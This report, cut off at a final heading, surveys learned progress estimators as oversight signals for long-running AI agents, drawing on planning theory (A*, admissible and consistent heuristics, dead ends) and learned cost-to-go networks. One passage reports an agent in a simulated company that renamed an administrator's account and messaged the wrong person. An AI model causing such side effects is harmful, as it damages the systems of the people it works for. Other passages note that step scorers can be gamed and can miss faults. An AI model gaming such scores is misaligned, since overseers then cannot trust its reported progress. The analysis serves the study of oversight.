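# Learned progress estimators as oversight signals for AI agents on long tasks

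## What a progress estimator is and why long tasks invite one

A progress estimator is a learned model that scores how close an AI agent is to finishing its task. An agent here is a language model or robot controller that acts step by step and observes the result of each step before taking the next. The estimator takes in the agent's current situation, or the record of its run so far, and usually returns a number between 0 and 1. Developers want this score because the most dependable feedback, whether the result was right, normally arrives only at the end. That is soon enough for a short task, but agents now take on long ones. An essay from early 2026, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, roughly estimated that one leading model succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a person about 12 hours.

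### A bug repair in the field's terms

An agent that repairs software bugs starts with a bug report and a copy of the code. The state is everything that affects what can happen next, above all the contents of the files. An action is one step, such as searching for a function name, opening a file, changing a line or running a test. The policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that chooses the agent's next action. A rollout is one complete run of the policy, from the bug report to the submitted repair. The agent rarely sees the whole state, only search results and the files it has opened, so a model that scores the agent's position often has to use the history of the run.

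When the agent submits, a test suite runs. It includes tests that failed because of the bug and tests that already passed. The reward is 1 if all of them now pass and 0 otherwise. A single number like this for the whole run is called a sparse outcome reward. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on such tasks and found that runs averaged about 80 to 120 turns (rounds of model output and tool response), depending on the training method.

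### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose a repair takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, has a 0.95^100 chance of success, or about 0.6%. At 99% per step, the chance rises to 37%. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the general formula, p^N for N steps of reliability p, and note that an agent at 99% falls below even odds at 69 steps. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) shows that if the risk of failure per unit of time is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 95% agent, for example, completes 50 steps 7.7% of the time and 100 steps 0.6% of the time.

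Real agents do both better and worse than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of requests to simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks on average, which predicts 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap arises because a chain's grader skips some intermediate checks, and part probably because a model that copes with the start of a chain tends to cope with the rest. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, average success across ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, and for most models the drop from short to medium tasks was already steeper than independent errors would produce. The explanation there is that agents tend to persist in a wrong move. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a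 run to 0.44 in the last.

So p^N is a baseline, and the actual success rate depends heavily on whether errors persist. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that has a 3% chance of making an error at each step. After an error, each further step carries a 5% chance of irreversible failure. If the agent never recovers from errors, it survives 100 steps about one time in ten. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, it survives about six times in ten.

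The same team had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from start to finish. The original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These are one model's readings, with no second annotator, but they suggest that there would often have been evidence on which to base an outside score during the run.

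### What a single reward at the end leaves out

Rare success also leaves reinforcement learning with little to learn from, because it shifts a policy toward the actions that earned reward. In a common version, the learner samples a group of rollouts of the same task and favours those that scored above the group's average. With a success rate of 0.6%, a group of eight rollouts contains no success about 95% of the time. All eight rewards are then zero, so no rollout scores above the average and the policy learns nothing from the group.

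*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two further losses, using a request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. In one attempt, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. In another, it moves the alarm and switches off one of the two others. The first loss is that both attempts receive zero, although the second did more of the task. The second loss is that, within the second attempt, the steps that changed something get the same credit as a step that only looked something up.

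When an agent is rewarded only for completing a task, the training signal fades exponentially as the task gets longer. A reward that equals 1 with small probability P, and 0 otherwise, has a mean of P and a standard deviation of about √P, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √P. If the task takes n independent steps, each with reliability p, then P = p^n and the ratio is about p^(n/2). Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove this scaling for policy updates in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. In a task they simulated, a single success took more than 12 million samples. They also show that, under their assumptions, rewarding each subproblem as the agent solves it removes the exponential decay, and the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n.

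Even when an agent has definitely failed, it may not be possible to trace the failure to a faulty step. In mathematics, checking a final answer usually means checking the derivation line by line. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that agents, by contrast, often fail because they left something out, such as never opening a file or never gathering evidence, so no visible step is clearly wrong.

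### Outcome against step-by-step supervision, a short history

The distinction between judging results and judging steps took its present form in work on mathematical reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model trained to grade final answers with one trained on human judgments of every step in a solution. The model trained on steps did significantly better but required 800,000 human labels, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-task agents. Models that score steps became known as process reward models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the many attempts since late 2023 to produce step labels automatically.

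Attention then returned to outcome rewards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, relied on them alone, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts its approach with the step-scoring that many people believe OpenAI used. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a checker exists but sparse, while process rewards are denser but harder to collect and easier for a policy to exploit if poorly designed. Long agent tasks have reopened the choice between them, because the sparse signal is weakest on these tasks and, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody can pay for hundreds of thousands of human step labels on each new kind of task.

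### Three scores for one state

The question "How close is the agent?" has at least three reasonable answers. In the bug repair example, the bug makes four tests fail. After 40 actions, three of them pass and nothing else has broken. The fourth needs a one-line change in a file the agent has not opened.

The cost-to-go is the least total cost of reaching the goal from a state. If every action costs 1, it is the fewest actions left. Here those are opening the file, changing the line, running the tests and submitting, so the cost-to-go is 4. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, state the rule that ties these numbers together:

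C(s) = the minimum, over the available actions, of [cost of the action + C(next state)]

C is infinite if the goal is out of reach. An agent that knew C exactly could avoid wasted steps by always picking the action with the smallest sum. Planning programs seldom have the exact value of C, so they use an estimate called a heuristic. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates C, and consistent if it never falls by more than the cost of the step taken.

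The value function gives the reward an agent can expect to collect from a state onward under a given policy. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount for lateness, the value is the chance that the policy succeeds from that state. If the policy finishes the repair in five of twenty fresh runs from a state, the estimated value of that state is 0.25. The value could be this low even if the remaining repair is easy, because the policy might often return to a file it has already worked on and break it again.

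Progress, finally, is the share of the work done, and three tests out of four make 0.75.

| Score | What it measures | For this state | Does a better policy change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-to-go | fewest actions left | 4 | no |
| Value function | chance that this policy succeeds from here | 0.25 | yes |
| Progress | share of the work done | 0.75 | no |

All three are correct, and they can diverge. If the last test required a redesign of the program, the cost-to-go might jump to 60 while progress stayed at 0.75. Progress can also fall. Cui and colleagues start with the share of broken tests that the agent has fixed. If any previously passing tests now fail, they subtract 0.1 plus half the share of previously passing tests that now fail. In the example, if one of 200 previously passing tests broke, the score would drop from 0.75 to about 0.65.

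Builders of progress estimators have aimed at each of these quantities and often call them all "progress", so it helps to check which one a paper estimates. In *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025) train a network to estimate cost-to-go. The step score in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is a chance of success. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), a model compares an image of a scene with a demonstration and returns a completion percentage. Unlike the others, an estimate of the value function becomes outdated when training changes the policy it describes.

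Sometimes progress can be measured directly, without a learned model. Cui and colleagues run the test suite on a copy of the code during the agent's run, and Ma and colleagues rerun a task's acceptance checks after every turn. This works in training, where the checks are available. But an agent repairing a new bug for a customer has no hidden test suite, and a robot moving parcels has only its cameras and joint sensors, so both need a learned estimate of progress.

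### Four uses of the estimate

The first use is as a training reward. Each action is rewarded with the change in the score that it caused, so an edit that fixes the third of four tests immediately receives 0.25. Ma and colleagues trained agents this way, using measured progress, on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Their smallest model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, against 67.5% for the best outcome-only method. For their largest model, the lead was only 0.2 points. When they added only the final progress to each run's total reward, without crediting it to the turn that made it, the gain over outcome rewards was no longer consistent.

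The system can also use scores to choose between candidates, by generating several actions or several whole runs and keeping the one with the highest score. Zheng and colleagues describe this as the main early use of process reward models. It leaves the policy unchanged, but picking the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates whose scores are too high.

A less visible use is filtering training data. Developers train new policies on records of earlier runs, and they can use progress estimates to choose which records, or which parts of them, to give more weight. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) mention this use for robot demonstrations in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. If the estimator mistakenly gives part of a run a high score, the new policy may be trained to imitate it.

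Lastly, the estimate can serve as a run-time alarm. If the score stalls or falls, the system stops the agent, sends it back to an earlier state or calls a person. An alarm that triggers at a fixed threshold, such as 0.3, needs scores that mean roughly the same thing on every task, whereas choosing between two runs only requires the estimator to rank them correctly.

### What "safe supervision" means

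In this report, supervision by a progress score is safe if no more wrong or harmful outcomes go unnoticed than would under the previous oversight of the same work.

Whether supervision is safe is a separate question from whether the agent improves. Suppose an agent botches 20 of 100 repairs, and an engineer who reads every repair catches all 20. The team then trains the agent on a progress score, failures fall to 10, and the engineer saves time by no longer reading repairs that score above 0.9. If four of the 10 bad repairs score above 0.9, the agent has improved but the supervision is unsafe, because four faults now ship unnoticed. A score that raises many false alarms takes extra time and money but can still be safe.

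The word "harmful" is there because an agent can complete a task and still leave damage behind. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed the administrator's account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. A score based on whether the code was copied and the server was running would have stayed near zero, correctly indicating a problem. But if the agent had found the code some other way, the same score would have risen to 1 even though the account still had the wrong name.

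Catching an estimator's mistakes requires a check that doesn't miss the same errors. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step scorers can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to gaming, but tests can miss errors too. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench, a standard collection of real bug reports, in which about 31% of the repairs that passed did so only because the tests were too weak to expose their faults. An estimator trained on those test results would rate such repairs as finished, and an evaluation using the same tests would count that rating as correct. A score can also measure progress on the work correctly but miss an error in the final answer. On the 20-subtask chains that Wan and colleagues kept after screening out suspect tasks, 77% of failing runs brought the system to the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer.

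Wang, Niu and colleagues collected 3,156 robot episodes with human labels for mistakes such as dropped objects, so that their estimator could learn to lower its score when a mistake undid progress. But all the episodes end in success, so it is also unclear how the estimator scores a run that never recovers.

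## What planning theory guarantees about distance estimates

Planning researchers have estimated distances to a goal since the 1960s and have proved what such estimates can guarantee. Their setting is easier than repairing a bug because a planning program knows every available action, its cost and the state it leads to, and can simulate routes before anyone acts. If an estimate misleads a planner under these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to work better for an agent.

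The best-known guarantee is for A*, a search algorithm that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. A* looks for the lowest-cost route from a start state to a goal, guided by a heuristic h that estimates the remaining cost, or cost-to-go. Unlike a progress score, h is lower when the goal appears closer.

### How A* searches

A* gives each state n that it finds a number:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

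Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, so f(n) estimates the total cost of a solution that passes through n. The program keeps an open list of states it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of states it has explored. Dinh and Dinh (2013), in *Inconsistency and Accuracy of Heuristics with A\* Search*, give the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

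1. Put the start state on the open list with g = 0.
2. Move the state with the lowest f from the open list to the closed list.
3. If that state is a goal, stop and return the route to it.
4. Otherwise expand it, which means generating every state that one action leads to. Put the new states on the open list. If the program already knew one of them but has now found a cheaper route to it, record the cheaper route and, if the state was on the closed list, reopen it.
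5. Go back to step 2. If the open list is empty, report failure.

Suppose the optimal solution has cost 10 and A* has found a route to a goal with cost 12. That goal is on the open list with f = 12, since h is 0 at a goal. A* has not yet followed the optimal route to its end, so some state n on that route is also on the open list, with the correct g. If h is admissible, h(n) is at most the remaining cost, so f(n) is at most 10 and A* picks n before the goal at 12. The same holds for every later state on the optimal route, so A* reaches the goal at cost 10 first.

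The argument collapses if h is too high at n. With an overestimate of 5, f(n) could be 15, and A* would return the route that costs 12. A* can therefore afford optimism but not pessimism. (The safe direction of error reverses when the estimate becomes a training reward.)

Underestimating the remaining distance still slows A* down. An h of 0 everywhere is admissible, but it gives A* no guidance. A* has to expand every state it meets whose f is below the cost of the best solution. Higher admissible values of h raise f above that cost for more states, so A* can skip them. Wilt and Ruml (2016) summarise the usual advice for A* in *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* as bigger is better.

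### When neighbouring scores disagree

A heuristic is consistent if, for every action that leads from a state s to a state s' at cost c(s,s'),

h(s) ≤ c(s,s') + h(s')

If state s' is 3 from the goal and a step of cost 1 leads from s to s', then s is at most 4 from the goal. A score above 4 at s therefore contradicts a score of 3 at s'.

Any consistent heuristic that is 0 at the goals is also admissible. Dinh and Dinh prove a general version of this by adding up the decreases in h along a least-cost path from s to a goal. The decreases sum to h(s) because h is 0 at the goal. Each decrease is at most the cost of its step, and the step costs sum to the true cost-to-go, so h(s) is at most the true cost-to-go. However, an admissible heuristic can be inconsistent.

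Take a state p with a score of 8 and a neighbour q, one step of cost 1 away, with a score of 3. If the heuristic is admissible, the true cost from p is at least 8. One way to the goal from p goes through q, so 1 plus the true cost from q is also at least 8. The true cost from q is then at least 7, and the program can safely raise q's score from 3 to 7. This correction is called pathmax:

h(q) ← max( h(q), h(p) − c(p,q) )

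When every move can be undone at the same cost, the reasoning also works backwards, from a state to the one before it. Applying it in both directions is called bidirectional pathmax. *Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice* (Felner, Zahavi and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a parent state has a score of 2, its two children have scores of 5 and 1, and every step costs 1. The child's score of 5 improves the parent's score to 4, which then improves the other child's score to 3.

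An inconsistent heuristic can make A* expand the same state more than once. In another of their examples, the start leads to b, at cost 1 and with a score of 6, and to c, at cost 3 and with a score of 1. The goal lies beyond c at a further cost of 5. A* compares f(b) = 7 with f(c) = 4, expands c and finds the goal at a total cost of 8. It then expands b, because 7 is less than 8, and finds a step of cost 1 from b to c. This lowers the cost of reaching c to 2, so A* has to expand c again before it can return the best route, which has a total cost of 7. This cannot happen with a consistent heuristic, because A* has always found the lowest-cost route to a state by the time it first expands it. Pathmax does not prevent the repeated expansion, because it corrects scores only along routes the search has already followed, and A* had not yet gone through b when it first expanded c.

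In the worst case, a search with an inconsistent heuristic expands the same states so many times that each extra state doubles the work. Alberto Martelli constructed a family of graphs with this property in 1977, and the one with six states takes 16 expansions. This result gave inconsistent heuristics a bad reputation for decades.

Zhang, Sturtevant and colleagues (2009), in *A\* Search with Inconsistent Heuristics*, showed that inconsistent heuristics mostly don't deserve their bad name. A* reopens a state only when it finds a lower-cost route to it, so each reopening lowers that state's g by at least some minimum amount. A state can be reopened a huge number of times only if the first route to it had a very high cost. Exponential work therefore requires costs that grow exponentially with the size of the graph, as they do in Martelli's construction. If every step costs 1, a search that visits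 N different states needs at most N² expansions. For 1,000 states that is a million expansions, whereas the old bound of 2^N allows a number about 300 digits long.

An inconsistent heuristic can still add noticeable work to an A* search. Zhang and colleagues ran A* on 116 maps from commercial video games, with several tables of distances as heuristics. Consulting only one table at each location made the heuristic inconsistent. On the hardest problems, A* then needed 74,392 expansions on average, of which 57,183 were repeats. Bidirectional pathmax cut the total to 17,368. When A* instead used the highest value from all the tables at every location, which is a consistent heuristic, it needed 9,341.

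The same team used a more artificial test to show how much error can be corrected using neighbouring scores. On large empty grids, they gave each state its exact distance with probability one half and a score of 0 otherwise. On the hardest problems, A* needed 676,190 expansions without the correction and 991 with it.

Inconsistency sometimes even helps. Felner and colleagues solved 100 Rubik's cubes, each 14 moves from the solution, with IDA*, a low-memory relative of A* that repeats work whether or not the heuristic is consistent. With one fixed table lookup per state, the search generated 90.9 million states on average. Choosing at random among 24 equivalent lookups reduced this to 9.7 million, and adding bidirectional pathmax reduced it to 3.8 million. If a consistent heuristic gives a uselessly low score at one state, it must also give low scores nearby, so the search can spend a long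 time in a region that only looks promising. A different lookup at the next state often gives a higher value, which stops the search from going further into that region. With four lookups at every state, inconsistency gave almost no advantage, because four values already supply enough variety.

### A check that needs no true distance

For oversight, the useful part of this theory is that scores can refute each other. A fall from 8 to 3 in one step of cost 1 is impossible for true distances, so at least one of the two scores is wrong, and anyone with a log of the run can see that without knowing the right answer. The size of the violation is

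h(s) − c(s,s') − h(s')

which here is 8 − 1 − 3 = 4. Whenever this number is positive, the overestimate at s and the underestimate at s' add up to at least that much. The number does not show how the error divides between them. In classical planning, admissibility settles the matter and the lower score is at fault. A learned heuristic usually comes without that assurance, so the 8 may be the mistake.

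The check applies only to estimates of cost-to-go. A score for the share of work done can properly jump from 0.5 to 0.75 when one edit fixes a test. The check also applies only to falls in the estimate, unless the agent can undo the step at the same cost. When every action costs 1, the true distance can fall by at most 1 per action but can rise by any amount. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may have added 50 steps to its task, so a sudden rise in estimated distance can be correct.

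The consistency check's greater weakness is that it detects overestimates of distance more reliably than underestimates. If a state is 5 steps from the goal but has a score of 8, the score must drop from 8 to 0 over the five steps of the shortest route. At least one of those steps must therefore lower the score by more than 1, which is a violation, though the agent may never take that route. A state that is 8 steps away but has a score of 2 need not produce a violation anywhere. If all the scores in a region are too low by similar amounts, they are consistent with one another, and a heuristic of 0 everywhere passes every test.

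An estimator that passes the consistency check more often is not necessarily more accurate. Dinh and Dinh tested a family of admissible heuristics on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In many cases, the more accurate heuristics were also more inconsistent. Although a violation proves that an estimator has made an error, the absence of violations is only weak evidence that it is accurate. The errors that matter most to an overseer are those that make a bad state look good.

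### Two swapped tiles

The 15-puzzle gives the clearest example of such an error. It is a 4 × 4 frame that holds 15 numbered tiles and one empty square, and a move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. The classic heuristic, Manhattan distance, adds up how many squares each tile is from its proper place, counted horizontally and vertically. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so the total changes by exactly 1. The heuristic is therefore consistent, and it is admissible because no solution can take fewer moves than the total.

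If someone lifts tiles 14 and 15, which are side by side in the bottom row, out of the solved puzzle and swaps them, each tile is one square from its goal position. The Manhattan distance is therefore 2, but no sequence of moves can solve the puzzle.

*A Modern Treatment of the 15 Puzzle* (1999) proves this in a few lines by counting swaps. Every move swaps the gap with a tile. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move also takes the gap to a square of the other colour, so the gap can return to its corner only after an even number of moves. This arrangement differs from the solved one by a single swap, which an even number of swaps can never produce. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, W. W. Johnson proved in 1879 that such odd arrangements are unreachable, and W. E. Story proved in the same year that all the even ones are reachable. So with the gap in its corner,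 exactly half of all arrangements cannot be solved.

The heuristic is both admissible and consistent here. The puzzle can't be solved, so its true cost-to-go is infinite and a score of 2 is not an overestimate. Admissibility rules out only overestimates, so it allows a dead end to have any score, however low. The score also changes by exactly 1 with every move, so it never falls too fast and bidirectional pathmax has nothing to correct. A solvable puzzle two moves from completion also has a score of 2, so no threshold on Manhattan distance can distinguish it from the unsolvable one.

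### What the rest of the search contributes

A* would still handle the swapped tiles correctly. It would never declare the puzzle solved, and with enough time and memory it would empty its open list and report failure. To do this, it would have to exhaust every arrangement reachable from the swapped one, about 10 trillion of them, the same number as in the solvable half. The search, rather than the heuristic, produces the correct result, and an agent that acts on the heuristic's score alone does no such search.

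One safeguard is A*'s goal test, which stops the search when a state meets the goal condition, whatever its heuristic score. Wilt and Ruml show why this matters with TopSpin, a puzzle in which the player sorts a ring of numbered disks by reversing short stretches of it. Their version has 12 disks, each move reverses four of them, and the heuristic uses only the positions of disks 0 to 5. A ring with those six in order and disks 10 and 11 swapped gets a score of 0, the same as the solved ring, although the player has to move some of the six out of place to fix it. By their count, the states with a score of 0 form two separate regions of 360 states each, and only one region contains the goal. Software that treated a score of 0 as "finished" would be wrong about 719 of these 720 states.

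Another safeguard is the running cost g. A misleading path may have a low h throughout, but g grows with every step, so g + h eventually exceeds the total for some other path, and A* switches to that one. An agent that uses only its latest progress score lacks this safeguard, and it will rate a state that looks three steps from completion as highly after 200 steps as after 20.

A* can switch to another branch because its open list keeps every alternative it has passed over. The moves on the abandoned branch were only computed, so there is nothing to undo. An agent that edits a copy of the code can do something similar by saving versions and returning to them. But an agent that has sent an email or overwritten a customer's records may not be able to return to an earlier state.

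### Following the estimate alone

Some planning methods rely more heavily on the estimate. Greedy best-first search keeps the open list and the goal test but ignores g, so it always expands the state with the lowest h. It gives up the guarantee of an optimal solution in exchange for speed. *GONDOR to the Rescue* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard when any solution will do, but highly sensitive to errors in the heuristic. Hill climbing also drops the open list and moves to a state with a lower h whenever it finds one, which is what an agent does if it takes whichever action most improves its progress score.

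Both methods have trouble with detours, necessary steps that make the estimated distance grow. For example, a robot stands on square 3 of a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 6 and has to reach square 6. A locked door separates squares 4 and 5, and the key lies on square 0. Each move to a neighbouring square counts as one step, and so does picking up the key. The door opens once the robot has the key. The heuristic is the robot's distance in squares from square 6, which is admissible and consistent.

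| Situation | Estimate | True cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| Start, square 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Step towards the door, square 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Step towards the key, square 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Square 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Square 0, key still on the floor | 6 | 7 |
| Square 0, key in hand | 6 | 6 |

The estimate improves on the one wrong step, towards the door, and worsens on every step towards the key. Hill climbing therefore moves to the door and gets stuck. Greedy best-first search also goes to the door first, but it then takes squares 2, 1 and 0 from its open list and finds the key after one wasted expansion. *The GRT Planning System* (2011) reports the same pattern in a 3 × 3 grid, where the planner at first rejects the best move because fetching the key leads away from the goal. The paper gives this as the main reason why GRT and many similar planners handle such grids badly.

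A monitor that stopped the robot after three consecutive rises in estimated distance would also fail on this run, because it would stop the robot on square 0, one action before the robot would have picked up the key. Software repairs contain similar stretches. For example, when an agent replaces a shared function, several passing tests may fail until the agent has updated every call to it.

Square 4 lies in what planners call a local minimum, a region from which every route to the goal passes through a state with a higher score. The robot's score has to rise from 2 to 6 before it can get out. The swapped puzzle has no way out, but both situations can show the same low, steady score.

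*When does Weighted A\* Fail?* (Wilt and Ruml, 2012) found that an estimator's average error did not predict how often a search went wrong on a set of standard puzzles and navigation problems. On a sliding-tile puzzle with equal move costs, the heuristic was off by 33% on average, and greedy search worked well. When the cost of a move depended on the tile, the average error was smaller, at 29%, but greedy search did badly. The average size of local minima was nearly the same in both puzzles, at 2.48 states in the first and 2.47 in the second, so it didn't predict the difference either. On two of the problems, greedy search expanded more states than A\*, although it is meant to be faster.

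Greedy search follows the order in which a heuristic ranks states, so dividing every true distance by 1,000 would produce a huge percentage error and still lead straight to the goal. How well the heuristic ranked states by the number of steps left did separate success from failure. In their later paper, Wilt and Ruml expressed this as a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree on every pair of states and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Greedy search worked on the problems where the correlation was above roughly 0.4 and failed on those below it, except for one navigation problem where it succeeded because the heuristic tracked the true cost so closely. The threshold comes from about a dozen problems and should not be applied to other settings, but it is probably true more generally that an estimator that helps an agent choose between actions needs to put the states within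 one task in the right order, which a low average error does not establish.

More information can even make a heuristic's ordering of states worse. Wilt and Ruml solved 51 Towers of Hanoi puzzles, each with four pegs and 12 disks, using two heuristics. One counted only the moves that the eight largest disks needed. The other also counted the moves for the four smallest disks, so its estimate was never lower and was usually closer to the true distance.

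| Heuristic | States expanded by A* | States expanded by greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Eight large disks only | 4,618,913 | 771 |
| All 12 disks, in two groups | 2,153,558 | 36,023 |

Compared with the cruder heuristic, the fuller one halved the work for A* but multiplied it by 47 for greedy search. The small disks have to move aside repeatedly to let the large ones through, so the player often has to undo a neat stack of small disks on the target peg. In one pair of states, the fuller heuristic gives 10 to a nearly solved state and 9 to one far from solved, while the cruder heuristic gives them 1 and 9. Adding easy, visible subgoals to an estimate can therefore reward moves that the solution later has to reverse.

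How often an estimate runs into dead ends and local minima depends on the kind of task. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed 30 families of benchmark problems under a heuristic that ignores everything an action destroys or uses up. Under such a heuristic, a truck with fuel for one more leg could still look able to complete a three-leg delivery, because driving never empties the tank. In 24 of the 30 families, no dead end looks solvable under the heuristic. In 17 of those 24, the number of steps needed to escape any local minimum stays within a fixed limit however large the problem grows, and 13 have no local minima at all. This helps explain why planners that follow such estimates did so well in competitions. But competition organisers chose these problems, so the 24-in-30 figure doesn't show how often dead ends arise in office work or software maintenance.

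*The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a planner that begins with a form of hill climbing and, if that fails, starts over with greedy best-first search, which can return to other branches. Its developers had first tried restarting the hill climb with random variations, but found no task on which a restart did significantly better than the previous attempt. The difficult tasks apparently had so many dead ends that random variation could not avoid them. Rerunning a failed agent with the same progress estimator could be similarly unhelpful, since every new attempt would follow the same misleading scores.

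## Learning a cost-to-go function and keeping it admissible

People designed the heuristics described so far by hand, using the rules of each puzzle. Few tasks allow that, so researchers train neural networks to estimate the cost-to-go. The network's errors then determine whether any of the guarantees still hold.

### Learning outward from the goal

DeepCubeA, a program from 2019, learned to solve the Rubik's Cube without human solutions. Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) explain the training in *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*. The method, approximate value iteration, turns the minimum rule for the cost-to-go into a training target. Nobody knows the neighbours' true distances, so the network's current estimates h stand in for them:

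target for s = min over moves of [ cost of the move + h(next state) ]

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Start from the solved cube and make k random moves, with k drawn evenly from 1 to 30.
2. Try each of the 12 possible moves from there and let the network score the results. A solved cube always scores 0.
3. Take the lowest score, add 1, and adjust the network so that its estimate for the scrambled cube moves towards this sum.

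At first only the 0 at the goal is reliable. Cubes one move from the goal therefore get correct targets immediately, cubes two moves away get them once the network has learned the first group, and so on. The scores in step 2 come from a frozen copy of the network. The team replaced this copy only when the training error fell below a threshold, because replacing it every round sometimes made training unstable.

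After training on 10 billion examples, the network guided a version of A* that gives less weight to g, the cost so far. The search solved all 1,000 test cubes, 60.3% of them by a shortest route. Most of the other solutions were two moves longer than necessary, and a few were four moves longer. The heuristic was not admissible, because it overestimated the distance for about a third of 100,000 cubes with known distances, though by more than one move in only 2.6% of cases.

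### Why the minimum comes out too low

Taking a minimum over noisy estimates gives a result that is too low on average, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose a state has three neighbours, each truly 10 moves from the goal, and the network scores each of them 8 or 12 with equal chance, independently. All three score 12 with probability 1/8, and otherwise the minimum is 8. The expected minimum is

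7/8 × 8 + 1/8 × 12 = 8.5

With a step cost of 1, the target for the state averages 9.5, although its true distance is 11.

A learner that picks the option with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one it has overrated. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this the optimizer's curse. The size of the bias depends on the number of options. If m options are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-looking option is overrated by (m−1)/(m+1) on average, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). That is 0.33 for two options and 0.85 for the cube's 12 moves. Even if the errors are not independent, the best-looking option is overrated by at least √(C/(m−1)) when the errors sum to zero across the m options and have a mean square of C. When one option is clearly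 better than the rest, noise seldom changes the choice and the bias is smaller.

Errors differ from state to state, so they can change the order of states, and an estimate that is too low enters the targets of neighbouring states and spreads. A uniform bias would leave the order unchanged and do little harm. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed the equivalent problem in Atari games, where networks overestimated rewards. The estimates ended well above what the trained policies collected, and in two games with extreme overestimates, game scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their remedy picks the best option with one set of estimates and takes its value from another. If three neighbours are all at distance 10, an independent second set would average 10 for whichever neighbour the first set picked.

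This optimism is only an average tendency, so it does not make a heuristic admissible. DeepCubeA's training took a minimum at every update, and the network still overestimated the cost-to-go for a third of the cubes.

### Looking further before each update

A one-step target adds one exactly known cost to an estimate of all later costs, so errors can build up over a long chain of updates. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this on an artificial combination lock with 512 states, where one-step learning produced large errors and performed poorly at every setting tried.

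Hadar and colleagues instead run a small search from each sampled state, expanding 10, 50 or 100 states. Each expanded state then gets a new target:

target for s = min over states e at the edge of the search of [ exact cost from s to e + h(e) ]

In one of their diagrams, the goal is three moves away and the small search reaches it. The one-step target is 6, but the new target is 3, which is correct.

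The small search also changes which states the network trains on. Random scrambles cover the puzzle broadly, but a search keeps returning to states with low scores, including those whose scores are wrongly low. Training on the states that a search visits therefore gives later updates more chances to correct these errors.

The difference was largest when the final search expanded one state at a time and so relied most on the estimates. With that search, the one-step network solved 68.8% of the test Rubik's Cubes within ten minutes, and every network trained with searches did better. On 7 × 7 Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, the one-step network never solved more than 13.2% of the boards. The 2019 program had solved all its 7 × 7 boards with a search that relied more heavily on the estimate, so the size of this gap depends on the settings.

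Much of the gain on the Rubik's Cube seems to come from the choice of training states. Networks that trained on searched states but kept one-step targets did better than networks with longer targets, possibly because taking the minimum over a large search edge means choosing among a greater number of noisy estimates, which makes the targets too optimistic again. In 2019, Agostinelli and colleagues tried two-step targets on randomly scrambled cubes and found that training took five times as long with no improvement.

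One board from the 35-tile puzzle, a 6 × 6 version of the 15-puzzle, shows how far off a learned estimate can be. Three slides would put the bottom right of the board in order, but tiles 1, 2 and 7 in the top left also have to trade places. The one-step network estimated 3.1 moves, about what the bottom right needs alone. The six networks trained with searches estimated between 14.6 and 16.3, which is still too low, because the board needs at least 17 moves. Tile 2 is in the top-left corner and has to leave it, so the gap must travel there, which takes at least seven moves, and then to its own place in the bottom-right corner, which takes at least ten more.

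### Penalising overestimates during training

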